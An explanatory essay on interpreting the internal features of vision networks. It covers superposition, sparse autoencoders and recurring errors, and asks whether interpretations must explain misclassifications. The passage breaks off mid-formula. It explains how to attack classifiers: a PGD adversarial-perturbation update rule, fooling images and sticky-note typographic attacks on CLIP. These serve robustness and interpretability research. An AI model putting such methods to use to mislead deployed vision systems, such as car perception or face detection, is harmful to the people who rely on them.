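# Explaining the systematic errors of vision networks when interpreting their internal features

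## Vision networks, their features and the errors they repeat

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "dog" or "baseball". Nearly all classifiers now in use are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their rules by running the network on a large collection of images and adjusting millions of numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels people gave the pictures. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the trained network computes, often by describing what an internal component responds to. Different vision networks make many of the same mistakes, giving the same sort of wrong answer to the same sort of picture. These errors test the descriptions of components, because a component called a "dog detector" will sooner or later respond to a picture without a dog.

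### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The first layer computes new numbers from these, and each later layer computes its own from the output of the layer before. Networks often have dozens of layers. Each number a layer produces is an activation, and the component that produces it is a unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A unit "fires" when its output is large. In convolutional networks, which dominated the field for most of the 2010s, a unit takes its input from a small window of the image. Copies with the same weights cover the other positions, and the unit and its copies form a channel. Vision transformers, a later design, cut the image into patches and mix information between them, but they also pass lists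 of activations from layer to layer.

Vision networks build complicated features by stacking layers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours of work on the units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network for ImageNet, the standard collection of some 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It describes units in an early layer that fire on curved lines of a particular orientation. The weights show that each such unit adds up the output of earlier units that respond to short stretches of line along the curve, and subtracts the output of those that respond to the opposite orientation. In a later layer, a car unit combines the output of window units at the top of its patch of image and wheel units at the bottom. Two mirrored pathways detect dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each suppresses the other, and both feed a later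 unit that fires in either case.

The last step turns activations into an answer. Let h be the list of activations in the final layer before the output. For each class c, the network has a list of weights w_c of the same length, and the class score is z_c = w_c · h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and people call the largest of these the network's confidence. This number can mislead because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, points out that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to lower the evidence for the others. A confidence of 99% means that one class scored far above the others, which can happen even when the picture looks little like a member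 of that class.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step took 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of each true pair and lower that of every mismatched pair. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) To classify a photograph, the user writes one text per category, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP compares the photograph's vector with each text's vector, multiplies the similarities by a constant and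 applies softmax. In effect, the text encoder supplies the weights w_c that an ordinary classifier has to learn from labelled examples.

The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly without training on any of its images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. But CLIP's answers depend on how the user words the categories. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name into a sentence, and another 3.5 by averaging over eighty phrasings. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the word alone doesn't show which one the user means. CLIP also has to choose a category from the user's list, even when none of them is in the picture.

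### "Feature" in two senses

In interpretability, a feature is a property of images that a network tracks internally. Olah and colleagues define it in their glossary as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a single number that the network computes from the image. The simplest candidate is the activation of one unit. Some units fit this idea well, but one unit in InceptionV1 fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle trait that all three share. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

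Hence the more general idea of a feature as a direction. A layer of d units yields d activations, which fix a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a recipe that gives each unit a share, and a single unit is the special case in which one unit has the whole share. On this view the activations of a layer are approximately a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

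Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in the picture. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the formula implies that if two inputs differ mainly in one property, their activations should differ mainly along one direction. For example, if two photographs show the same dog, one with its ears up and one with its ears down, the point h should move along the direction for floppy ears and hardly at all along the others. The number of features n may exceed the number of dimensions d, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. This arrangement is called superposition.

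The formula is a hypothesis with a good deal of support. Researchers have found many such directions and have changed a model's output by changing the activations along them. It is less clear whether the formula covers everything a network represents. OpenAI researchers who studied the units inside CLIP reported in 2021 that the model could often identify whether a photograph came from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco unit. They supposed that the information was encoded along some direction or in a more complicated shape.

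The word "feature" also has a second sense, which often causes confusion. In much of the literature on robustness, a feature is a pattern in the pixels that helps predict the class label, whether or not any network has learned it. The terms "non-robust feature" and "spurious feature" both use this sense. A non-robust feature is a predictive pattern that a tiny change to the image can reverse; Stevinson and colleagues credit Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with tracing adversarial vulnerability to such patterns. A spurious feature accompanies a category in the training images without belonging to it, as green pasture accompanies cows. Outside these two terms, it is safest to keep "feature" for what goes on inside the network, because patterns in the data and directions in the network don't always correspond. A network may have no direction that tracks a pattern found in a million photographs,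 and one of its directions may respond to a mixture of patterns that nobody has named.

### How interpreters find and describe features

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A feature description is the label an interpreter gives a part, such as "dog snout". Three methods supply most of the evidence for these descriptions in vision networks.

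The oldest way to interpret a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. The interpreter runs a large dataset through the network, ranks the images by how strongly the unit fires and inspects the top of the list. This takes little effort and uses real photographs, but the top images alone can't separate features that usually appear together. Olah's lecture slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give the example of unit 409 in layer 4b of InceptionV1, whose top images show dog heads. The unit could be a dog head detector, but it could equally be a snout detector that takes in a wide area, or a detector for the kind of fur that grows only on heads. Images further down the list help, since a moderate activation on an imperfect example often shows which part of the picture the unit responds to.

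Feature visualization generates an image that activates a unit instead of searching for one. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel would have to change to make the unit fire more strongly, changes the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method can separate what makes the unit fire from what merely tends to appear with it. For unit 409, the result was a combination of snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which favours "dog head" over the rival descriptions. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit but has no recognizable content, so *Feature Visualization* adds constraints such as a penalty on fine-grained noise or a requirement that the image still work after small shifts and rotations. A single result can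 also mislead. One unit in an earlier layer yielded an image that suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the program had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to those of dog fur. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these synthetic images.

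Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions, and do not assume that single units are the right parts. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so only a few represent each picture. An SAE variant called TopK instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z multiplies one column of D, which is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Apart from the constant c, the reconstruction ĥ has the same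 form as the sum of aᵢvᵢ above. The interpreter still has to describe each dictionary entry, usually from the images that activate it most.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on all forty layers of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. They looked for features that fire on a whole family of ImageNet classes and on little else, and found some for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. By their strictest measure, 479 of the 491,520 dictionary entries covered such a family almost completely, compared with 6 among as many random directions and none among the original units. This is good evidence that SAEs find something the units do not show, but most of the dictionary needs some other kind of description, if one exists.

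### Errors that recur

A systematic error is a misclassification that recurs under conditions one can describe. To tell it from a random error, researchers can state the condition, collect new images that meet it, and check whether the network fails on them more often than on others. If different networks fail on the same images, that is further evidence that the error is systematic. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong and people mostly get right. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, classified about 2% of them correctly, some 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. If the failures had been accidents of ResNet-50's training run, DenseNet-121 would have classified most of the photographs correctly.

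When a class label is wrong, the fault lies in the dataset and the network may be right. For example, if a photograph of a desk with a computer mouse on it is labeled "desk", the correct answer "mouse" counts as an error. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorize the class list and check the images by hand to exclude such cases. An interpreter who skips this check may search the network for the cause of an annotator's mistake.

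Adversarial examples are the errors with the most exact definition. Let x be an image that the network f classifies as f(x). The ε-ball around x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the vertical bars measure the size of the change. Under the most common measure, that size is the largest change to any single colour value, so an ε of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 allows every value to move by up to 8 steps. An adversarial example is an image x′ inside the ball for which f(x′) differs from f(x), although a person would classify both alike. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the attack to test against:

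xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct class y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each colour value in the image to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and then applies Π, which moves any value outside the ε-ball back to its edge. After a few dozen rounds, the loss is usually high and the answer wrong. Feature visualization uses the same approach, but it raises the activation of a unit instead of the loss, and the image doesn't have to stay near a photograph.

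The best-known adversarial example needed only one such step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) altered the input to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. In the version reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the network labels a panda a "gibbon" after a change that nobody would notice. Adversarial training, which means training the network on such images with their correct class labels, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under PGD.

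Fooling images are pictures that mean nothing to people but that a network classifies with near certainty. They don't have to stay close to any photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They made the pictures by random mutation, keeping in each round the changes that raised the confidence of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. One image that scored as a baseball shows red stitching on a white background, with no ball. People who are told the label can often see the connection. The procedure had found what distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes, and a high class score did not require the rest of the object.

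Pareidolia differs in that people see the face too. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed three models a patch of wood grain that seems to contain a smiling face and asked what kind of face it was. All three answered "Human". Two still gave that answer after the patch was cut into tiles and shuffled until no face remained, and one of those two gave it even when the patch was a single flat colour. So one model may give the wrong answer because it responds to the arrangement of eyes and mouth, while another gives it for a different reason. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) found that a leading face detector, by contrast, does poorly at detecting the faces that people see in objects.

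Hendrycks and colleagues observed that classifiers tend to label a hummingbird feeder as a hummingbird even when no bird is near it, and that they associate snow with shovels. Classifiers can learn such spurious features because training labels apply to the whole photograph and don't mark which part shows the object. Sharkey and colleagues mention a network that recognized fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

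A typographic attack can be as simple as a handwritten word. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. In their leading example, a clock appears beside a note reading "taxi", and the model assigns 87.6% to "taxi". Across the whole collection, the models had to choose between the object and the word. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models fell from 99% to 40% when the notes carried words, while that of GPT-4o, a large chat model, fell by less than three percentage points.

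### A dog detector without a dog

When a unit described as a dog detector fires on something that is not a dog, either the description or the network may be wrong. The description was wrong for the unit that responded to the spoon. "Fur texture" covers both the spoon and the dogs, so under that description the response is not an error. But suppose PGD makes a unit fire on a photograph of a church, and the unit responds to dogs and only dogs in every unaltered picture. "Dog" may still be the best description of what the unit does, in which case its response to the church is an error by the network.

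A vision network can misclassify an image even when its units fire as described. OpenAI's researchers found a unit in CLIP that fires on pictures of piggy banks and on the string "$$$", and they described it as a finance unit. When they wrote dollar signs over a photograph of a dog, the model classified the photograph as a piggy bank. Dollar signs are related to finance, so the unit fired as described. The mistake arose later, when the class score for "piggy bank" drew on the unit.

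Sharkey and colleagues advise that when a test contradicts a description, the interpreter should revise the description or divide the network into different parts. Neither remedy allows for the possibility that the network made a mistake. But if interpreters can dismiss any unexpected firing as the network's error, no firing can count against their description of what a unit detects. If they can never do so, they have to extend the description to cover every exception, as in "dogs, certain spoons and one church", and a unit that detects whatever it fires on cannot make an error. Interpreters therefore have to decide which firings count against the description and which count against the network. Philosophers met the same problem in their theories of what mental states represent.

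## Deciding whether an interpretation must explain an error

An interpretation of a network describes its features and explains how they lead to its answers. When the network gives a wrong answer, the interpreter can try to explain it in terms of those features or set it aside. The arguments for explaining errors come mainly from the philosophy of science and AI safety. The arguments for setting them aside come from psychology, theories of explanation and the fact that datasets contain mistakes. Each argument holds for only some errors.

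### Failures as evidence of the mechanism

Philosophers of science call an explanation mechanistic when it shows how organized, interacting parts produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Interpreters often contrast a network's inner workings with its behaviour, because many algorithms can solve the same task and a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the network used. Williams and colleagues think this contrast is misleading because behaviour includes more than a benchmark score. They recommend studies that "systematically map unexpected behaviours in edge cases, identify patterns of breakdown" and look for the signatures of particular algorithms.

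The talk of signatures comes from research on animal minds. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, contrast tests of whether an animal or a machine solves a problem with tests that look for characteristic errors and biases. They prefer the latter because several different processes can produce the same success. The argument runs as follows:

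1. Different mechanisms can produce the same correct answers.
2. Different mechanisms tend to break down on different inputs.
3. So an interpreter who wants to know which mechanism a network uses has to study its failures as well as its successes.

There is good evidence that different mechanisms can give the same right answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

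Catherine Stinson, a philosopher of science at Queen's University in Canada, applied the argument to adversarial examples in Umeå University's 2022 online seminar *Adversarial Perception in Deep Neural Networks*. Stinson described much of this research as "a haphazard game of gotcha", in which researchers keep inventing new ways to make a network fail. In work on mechanistic explanation, by contrast, the pattern of successes and failures together counts as evidence that two systems share a type of mechanism. Stinson was asking whether networks recognize objects as people do. An interpreter usually studies only one network, but can still compare its pattern of failures with the pattern that a proposed mechanism would produce.

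The argument is weakest where it infers mechanisms from failures, because different mechanisms can also produce the same failure. For example, the three models that answered "Human" to Chen and colleagues' patch of wood grain did so for different reasons. A single error is therefore weak evidence of which mechanism produced it. The argument also doesn't require an interpretation to explain every error. It treats failures as evidence for choosing an interpretation, and an interpreter can use fifty errors that way and still leave the fifty-first unexplained.

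### Two descriptions and a thousand photographs

An invented example shows how errors can decide between descriptions of a feature. Suppose a network answers "dog" or "no dog" to 1,000 photographs, and one interpreter describes the feature behind the answer "dog" as "dog shape" while another describes it as "dog fur". The network is right about 950 photographs. These show ordinary dogs, which have both the shape and the fur, or things like cars and trees, which have neither, so both descriptions predict all 950 answers. In the other 50 photographs, the network wrongly calls 30 furry slippers and rugs "dog" and 20 closely shorn dogs "no dog". Only "dog fur" predicts these 50 answers.

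Over the whole collection, "dog shape" predicts 95% of the network's answers, which sounds respectable. To see how little the 950 photographs contribute to that description's credit, suppose that each description gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer it predicts and 0.1 to the other. For an ordinary dog, both descriptions give the network's answer a probability of 0.9. The ratio is 1, and the odds between the descriptions stay where they were, however many ordinary dogs the interpreters add. For a slipper that the network calls "dog", the probabilities are 0.9 under "dog fur" and 0.1 under "dog shape", so this one photograph multiplies the odds in favour of "dog fur" by 9. A second, independent photograph brings the factor to 81. (Thirty pictures of the same slipper would count for little more than one.)

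Some philosophers of statistics say a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. The 950 photographs are not a severe test of "dog shape", because the description would have passed even if the network relied on fur. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, discusses a similar complaint by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Many researchers infer from networks' high accuracy that networks recognize objects as people do, but Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for this remarkably weak.

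The argument from rival descriptions, then, is this:

1. Rival descriptions often agree on every answer the network gets right.
2. An answer can favour one description over another only if they give it different probabilities.
3. So the interpreter has to account for the errors in order to choose between the descriptions.

A critic can rightly answer that a picture helps to decide between rival descriptions whenever they disagree about it, even if the network gets it right. If the network had called the shorn dogs "dog", those correct answers would have counted against "dog fur" just as heavily. Researchers can also make pictures on which descriptions disagree. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which people call a cat and many networks call an elephant. An answer of "cat"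 from a network would have been just as informative. The conclusion therefore needs a small correction. The interpreter has to account for the pictures on which the rival descriptions differ, whether or not the network gets them right. Errors are still an easy way to find such pictures, because networks often go wrong when one property appears without another that usually accompanies it.

### Failures that a safety engineer has to foresee

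Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. An engineer who must decide whether a vision system is safe enough for a car has a particular interest in prediction:

1. The engineer wants an interpretation in order to foresee harmful behaviour.
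2. Much of the harm a vision system can do comes from its errors.
3. So an interpretation that covers only correct answers is of little use to the engineer.

Firestone mentions a school bus lying on its side on a wintry road, which a network classified as a snowplow. An interpreter who had tested a "school bus" feature only on upright buses could not have warned of this error. Stinson's examples of failure include modified traffic signs and an inability to detect Black faces. The failure on faces occurs without any tampering, and an account of a face detector that treated it as an exception would leave out what many of the people in front of the camera most need to know.

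People can predict an error without explaining it. A tester who photographs buses from every angle will find out when the network fails without looking inside it. But tests show only what happens under the conditions the tester thought of. In the invented example, an interpreter who has concluded that the feature represents "dog fur" can predict errors on fur coats even though none of the thousand photographs shows one.

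For a safety argument, an engineer needs to foresee only the errors that can happen where people use the network, including errors that someone causes on purpose. A system that reads chest scans from one type of machine, for example, will never receive a photograph of an overturned bus. A photograph altered by projected gradient descent would almost never arise by chance, so counting natural photographs can't show how often an attacker will supply one.

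### Competence and performance

Firestone's own argument concerns comparisons between people and machines, and it uses Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip, whereas a person who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and that they drop their toys because of poor hand control rather than ignorance.

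Applied to interpretation, the argument becomes:

1. A wrong answer can come from a limit on the input, on the permitted answers or on the test, while the underlying competence is intact.
2. An interpretation describes the underlying competence.
3. So it doesn't have to explain errors that come from such limits.

Firestone gives two cases in which a limit seems to account for part of the difference between people and networks. In the first, people fail to notice most adversarial changes, but they see the images through eyes that blur fine detail and on ordinary screens, which cannot show some of the smallest changes. Elsayed and colleagues therefore made adversarial images to fool networks fitted with a model of the retina. To make those networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features that also look doglike to people, who classified the picture as a dog when they saw it briefly.

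The other case concerns fooling images. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of 1,000 categories and can't answer "grey bars on a swirling background". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) similarly limited people to a fixed list of labels, and the participants picked the network's label more often than chance. Firestone concludes that a network that calls such an image a crossword puzzle may simply have chosen the closest available label.

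Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those results and found much less agreement. In the hardest of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants chose one of 48 labels for each of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants in one version of the experiment and 90% in the other agreed with the network more often than chance. But guessing produces one match on average, so two matches counted as above chance. By the same measure, blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

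Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten of the images and four labels for each. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano with more than 99% confidence, although its list of labels also included lighter, missile and table lamp. When people chose between volcano and those three labels, which are also things with a glowing curve, they hardly did better than chance. Across the ten images, they matched the network 28.5% of the time with alternatives chosen this way and 49.8% of the time with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. People can use the orange curve to narrow the choice to a group of glowing things, but the curve is enough for the network to assign one category. A short list of permitted answers can't account for that difference, so these errors still need an explanation.

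Interpreters also have reason for caution because Firestone compares kinds of system, while they usually study one trained network. Firestone cites Geirhos and colleagues, who trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category. These networks learned to classify by shape, and Firestone infers that networks of this type were capable of using shape but had never needed to. This may be true of the type, but the network that classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant had different weights. An accurate description of its features has to mention texture, and an interpreter can't credit it with a competence that only a retrained network has.

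The network's limits are also part of what an interpreter studies. Unlike a speaker's short memory, which is not part of English grammar, the softmax step that forces a choice among 1,000 categories is part of the classifier. If a feature for red stitching fires on red stitching and the network then outputs "baseball" because it has no better category, the description of the feature can stay as it is. But the interpretation of the whole network has to include the forced choice, because that choice explains the error.

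To show that an error comes from a limit on performance rather than a lack of competence, the interpreter has to name the limit, remove it and see whether the error goes away. Sometimes the error remains, as in a study by Kim and colleagues that Firestone describes, where nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All stayed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one version of the task, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the pictures were plain, so Firestone accepts that those networks lack the competence for the task. This may not be true of every network without feedback connections. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, distinguish mechanisms that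 are sufficient for visual reasoning from those that are necessary, and they conclude that feedback may not be necessary.

### One behaviour and one range of inputs

On the mechanistic view, an explanation starts from a phenomenon, and somebody has to choose it. An interpreter who explains how a network recognizes dogs in holiday photographs has chosen both a behaviour and a range of inputs. Let f(x) be the network's answer to image x, let g(x) be the answer that the interpretation predicts, and let D be a distribution, which specifies the images that can come up and how often each does. The interpretation's failure rate is then

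R_D(g) = P[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D.

The formula compares the prediction with the network's answer, not with the correct class label, so an interpretation can succeed on a picture that the network gets wrong. The rate also depends on D, so the same interpretation can have several correct failure rates. In the invented example, "dog shape" fails on 5% of the full collection, 0% of the 950 ordinary photographs and 100% of a collection of slippers that the network calls "dog".

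The argument for setting errors aside follows directly:

1. An interpretation explains a stated behaviour over a stated range of inputs.
2. Some errors occur only outside that range.
3. So the interpretation doesn't have to explain them.

A researcher who interprets a network for a narrow purpose can reasonably give a narrow account of it. Williams and colleagues lend this view some support. They reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts, and hold that the most useful level of description depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception.

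An interpreter who picks the range of images after seeing the errors can save any description. "Dog shape", for example, fits perfectly if the range includes only the photographs where it fits. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem when a description grows to cover every exception; here the range shrinks instead. To prevent this, the interpreter can fix the range before testing and define it without reference to the network's answers, such as "daylight photographs of whole animals". The description must then account for any error inside that range.

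Even an honestly chosen range can hide part of the network's mechanism. The network uses the same weights inside and outside the range. If those weights make it respond to fur, it does so even when every furry thing in the range is a dog. Interpreting the feature as "dog shape" would then predict every answer in the range but be wrong about the mechanism. Williams and colleagues want decompositions to support prediction and intervention "across different research contexts", and a description that fails when the photographs change does poorly by that standard. An interpreter who chooses a narrow range can leave errors outside it unexplained only if the interpretation makes no claim about what the network would do there.

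### What "approximately" permits

Physicists explain the motion of a ball on a slope by ignoring friction, and nobody rejects the explanation because real slopes have some. Such deliberate simplification is called idealization. Stinson, who presented the case for studying failures, also values idealization, and in *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models* (2022) uses it to make sense of network models of the mind whose units are poor copies of real neurons. An interpreter might reason in the same way about errors:

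1. A simplified account can explain how a system works even though it is false in some details.
2. Some errors are among those details.
3. So an account can explain how the network works without explaining those errors.

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, makes this reasoning precise. Williams and colleagues cite it as a formal version of the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network can serve different purposes. A researcher writes down a small causal model, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the causal model predicts.

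Suppose, in another invented case, that the model has two variables, F for "fur" and N for "snout", and gives the answer "dog" when both are present. The interpreter matches F to one direction in a layer's activations and N to another. The test uses two photographs, one of a shorn dog, which has a snout and no fur, and one of a rug, which has fur and no snout. The interpreter runs the network on the rug and records the activation along the fur direction. Then the interpreter runs the network on the shorn dog, but replaces the activation along the fur direction with the one from the rug. Under the model, F and N are now both present, so the answer should change to "dog". If the network's answer does change to "dog", the swap agrees with the model. After many swaps with many pairs of photographs, the interpreter calculates

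A = (swaps in which the network's answer matches the model's) / (all swaps).

If the model holds exactly, A is 1 for every set of swaps the interpreter might choose. If it holds approximately, A is lower, say 0.95. The model is then wrong about one swap in twenty, and A doesn't show which ones. The failures may be scattered among the photographs with no pattern. But A is also 0.95 if 5% of the pairs include a photograph taken at night and the model is wrong about exactly those pairs. In that case the model has left out something systematic about how the network handles darkness, and comparing the error to friction understates it.

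A also depends on the photographs. If the interpreter draws all the pairs from ordinary pictures, a model can score a perfect 1 and fail on every adversarial example. A stricter definition uses the worst case instead of the average, so the disagreement must stay below some bound for every permitted swap. If the permitted inputs include adversarial examples, a single one can refute the model. "Approximately" therefore means very little until the interpreter states which swaps the claim covers, how to measure a disagreement, and whether the figure is an average or a maximum.

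Idealization alone can't decide between interpretations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that the same phenomenon "may admit several incompatible idealizations". The "dog shape" interpretation was also a 95% approximation. Physicists can justify treating a slope as frictionless because they know they have left out friction and can add it back to get a better prediction. An interpreter who calls an error a detail should similarly be able to name the omitted factor and predict which way it pushes the answer. If the interpreter can't, and the errors share a describable condition, the interpretation is probably missing a variable.

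### Wrong class labels

When the class label is wrong, as when a photograph of a computer mouse on a desk is labelled "desk", there is no fault in the network to explain. This argument is hard to dispute for a single photograph.

An interpretation still has to predict the network's answer after the label is corrected. Suppose someone adds ten ordinary dogs to the invented collection and labels them "no dog" by mistake. The network answers "dog" each time, and the number of recorded errors rises from 50 to 60. Both descriptions predict the ten new answers, so these answers don't help the interpreter choose between them. The interpreter should remove the ten answers from the list of errors but keep them in the data.

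Mistakes in the training labels cause more trouble. If annotators labelled wolves as dogs throughout the training set, the network will probably learn to call wolves dogs. If the test labels contain the same mistake, its answer will be counted as correct. An interpreter who looks only at mismatches with the labels will then miss this behaviour, which an interpretation should include.

Some pictures also have no single right label. Firestone discusses one that people call a teapot and many networks call a golf ball, and points out that people would presumably rank "golf ball" high among their answers too. One visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and another "marble", and neither would have misperceived the statue. It can be even harder to separate a network's faults from those of its data with adversarial examples, and Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires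 a theory of artefacts for deep learning* calls for a theory to deal with them.

Whoever checks the labels should not see the network's answers while checking, because someone who knows that the network answered "mouse" is more likely to notice a mouse. Funke and colleagues show in one of their case studies how human bias can affect the interpretation of a comparison between people and machines.

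### Questions to put to an error

Testing the network on new pictures that meet the suspected condition will show whether the error is systematic. If a network normally fails on 5% of photographs, it should fail on about two out of forty new pictures of slippers. If it fails on twelve, it has trouble with slippers. An error that doesn't recur in similar pictures may depend on a quirk of one photograph, and most interpretations don't need to explain it.

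Two networks will share some errors by chance. If each is wrong about 50 out of 1,000 photographs and their errors are independent, they will share 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 errors on average. If they share 30, the errors probably have a common cause, such as a pattern in the training data, a difficulty in the pictures themselves or a set of wrong labels. Checking whether other networks make the same error helps the interpreter decide where to look for its cause. An error that only one network makes may still need explaining, because it may be the best clue to what is unusual about that network's features.

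Whether an error occurs in the conditions of use depends on who will use the network, on what pictures, and on whether anyone has both a reason and an opportunity to mislead it. A sticky note with a word on it costs almost nothing, so typographic attacks matter wherever strangers can put things in front of the camera. They may hardly matter for a system that sorts a museum's own photographs of its collection, although words that happen to appear in those photographs could still cause errors. For researchers who build misleading images to test interpretations, every error they can produce is within the conditions of use.

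*Does the error change which description fits?* Before looking at the network's answer, the interpreter writes down what each rival description predicts for the picture. If the predictions agree and are correct, the error can't help choose between the descriptions. If they differ, the interpreter has to explain the error, even if it is rare, confined to one network and unlikely to affect users, because it bears on whether the interpretation is true. If every prediction is wrong, the interpreter should check whether the feature fired as described. If it did, as with the finance unit and the dollar signs on the dog, the cause lies in a later layer or another feature. If it didn't, the interpreter has to decide whether the description is wrong or the feature misfired.

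## Deciding what a feature represents when it fires on the wrong thing

Suppose a feature in an animal classifier fires on photographs of horses, and an interpreter labels it "horse". It also fires on a photograph of a cow in a dark field. The network mistook the cow for a horse only if the feature represents horses, rather than whatever makes it fire. Philosophers have several theories of what determines what a feature like this represents, and the theories don't always imply the same answer in such cases.

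### A horse, or a cow at night

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the difficulty in 1987 against theories on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. The horse causes the state just as dogs do, so the theory can't explain why the state represents only dogs. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because such a theory leads to descriptions containing "or". If the classifier's feature represents "horse or cow at night", it was right about the cow, and if we add an "or" for every exception, the feature can never be wrong.

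John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and Steve Petersen, a philosopher, discuss the cow in a dialogue called *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Wentworth observes that most interpretability methods look for correlations, as the early philosophical theories did. Correlation actually favours the description with the "or". Take an invented collection of 1,000 photographs: 100 horses, 40 cows at night, 60 cows by day and 800 pictures with neither animal. The feature fires on 90 of the horses, 30 of the cows at night and nothing else. Let R record whether the feature fires on a photograph, and Z whether the description fits it. The mutual information between them is

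I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z)

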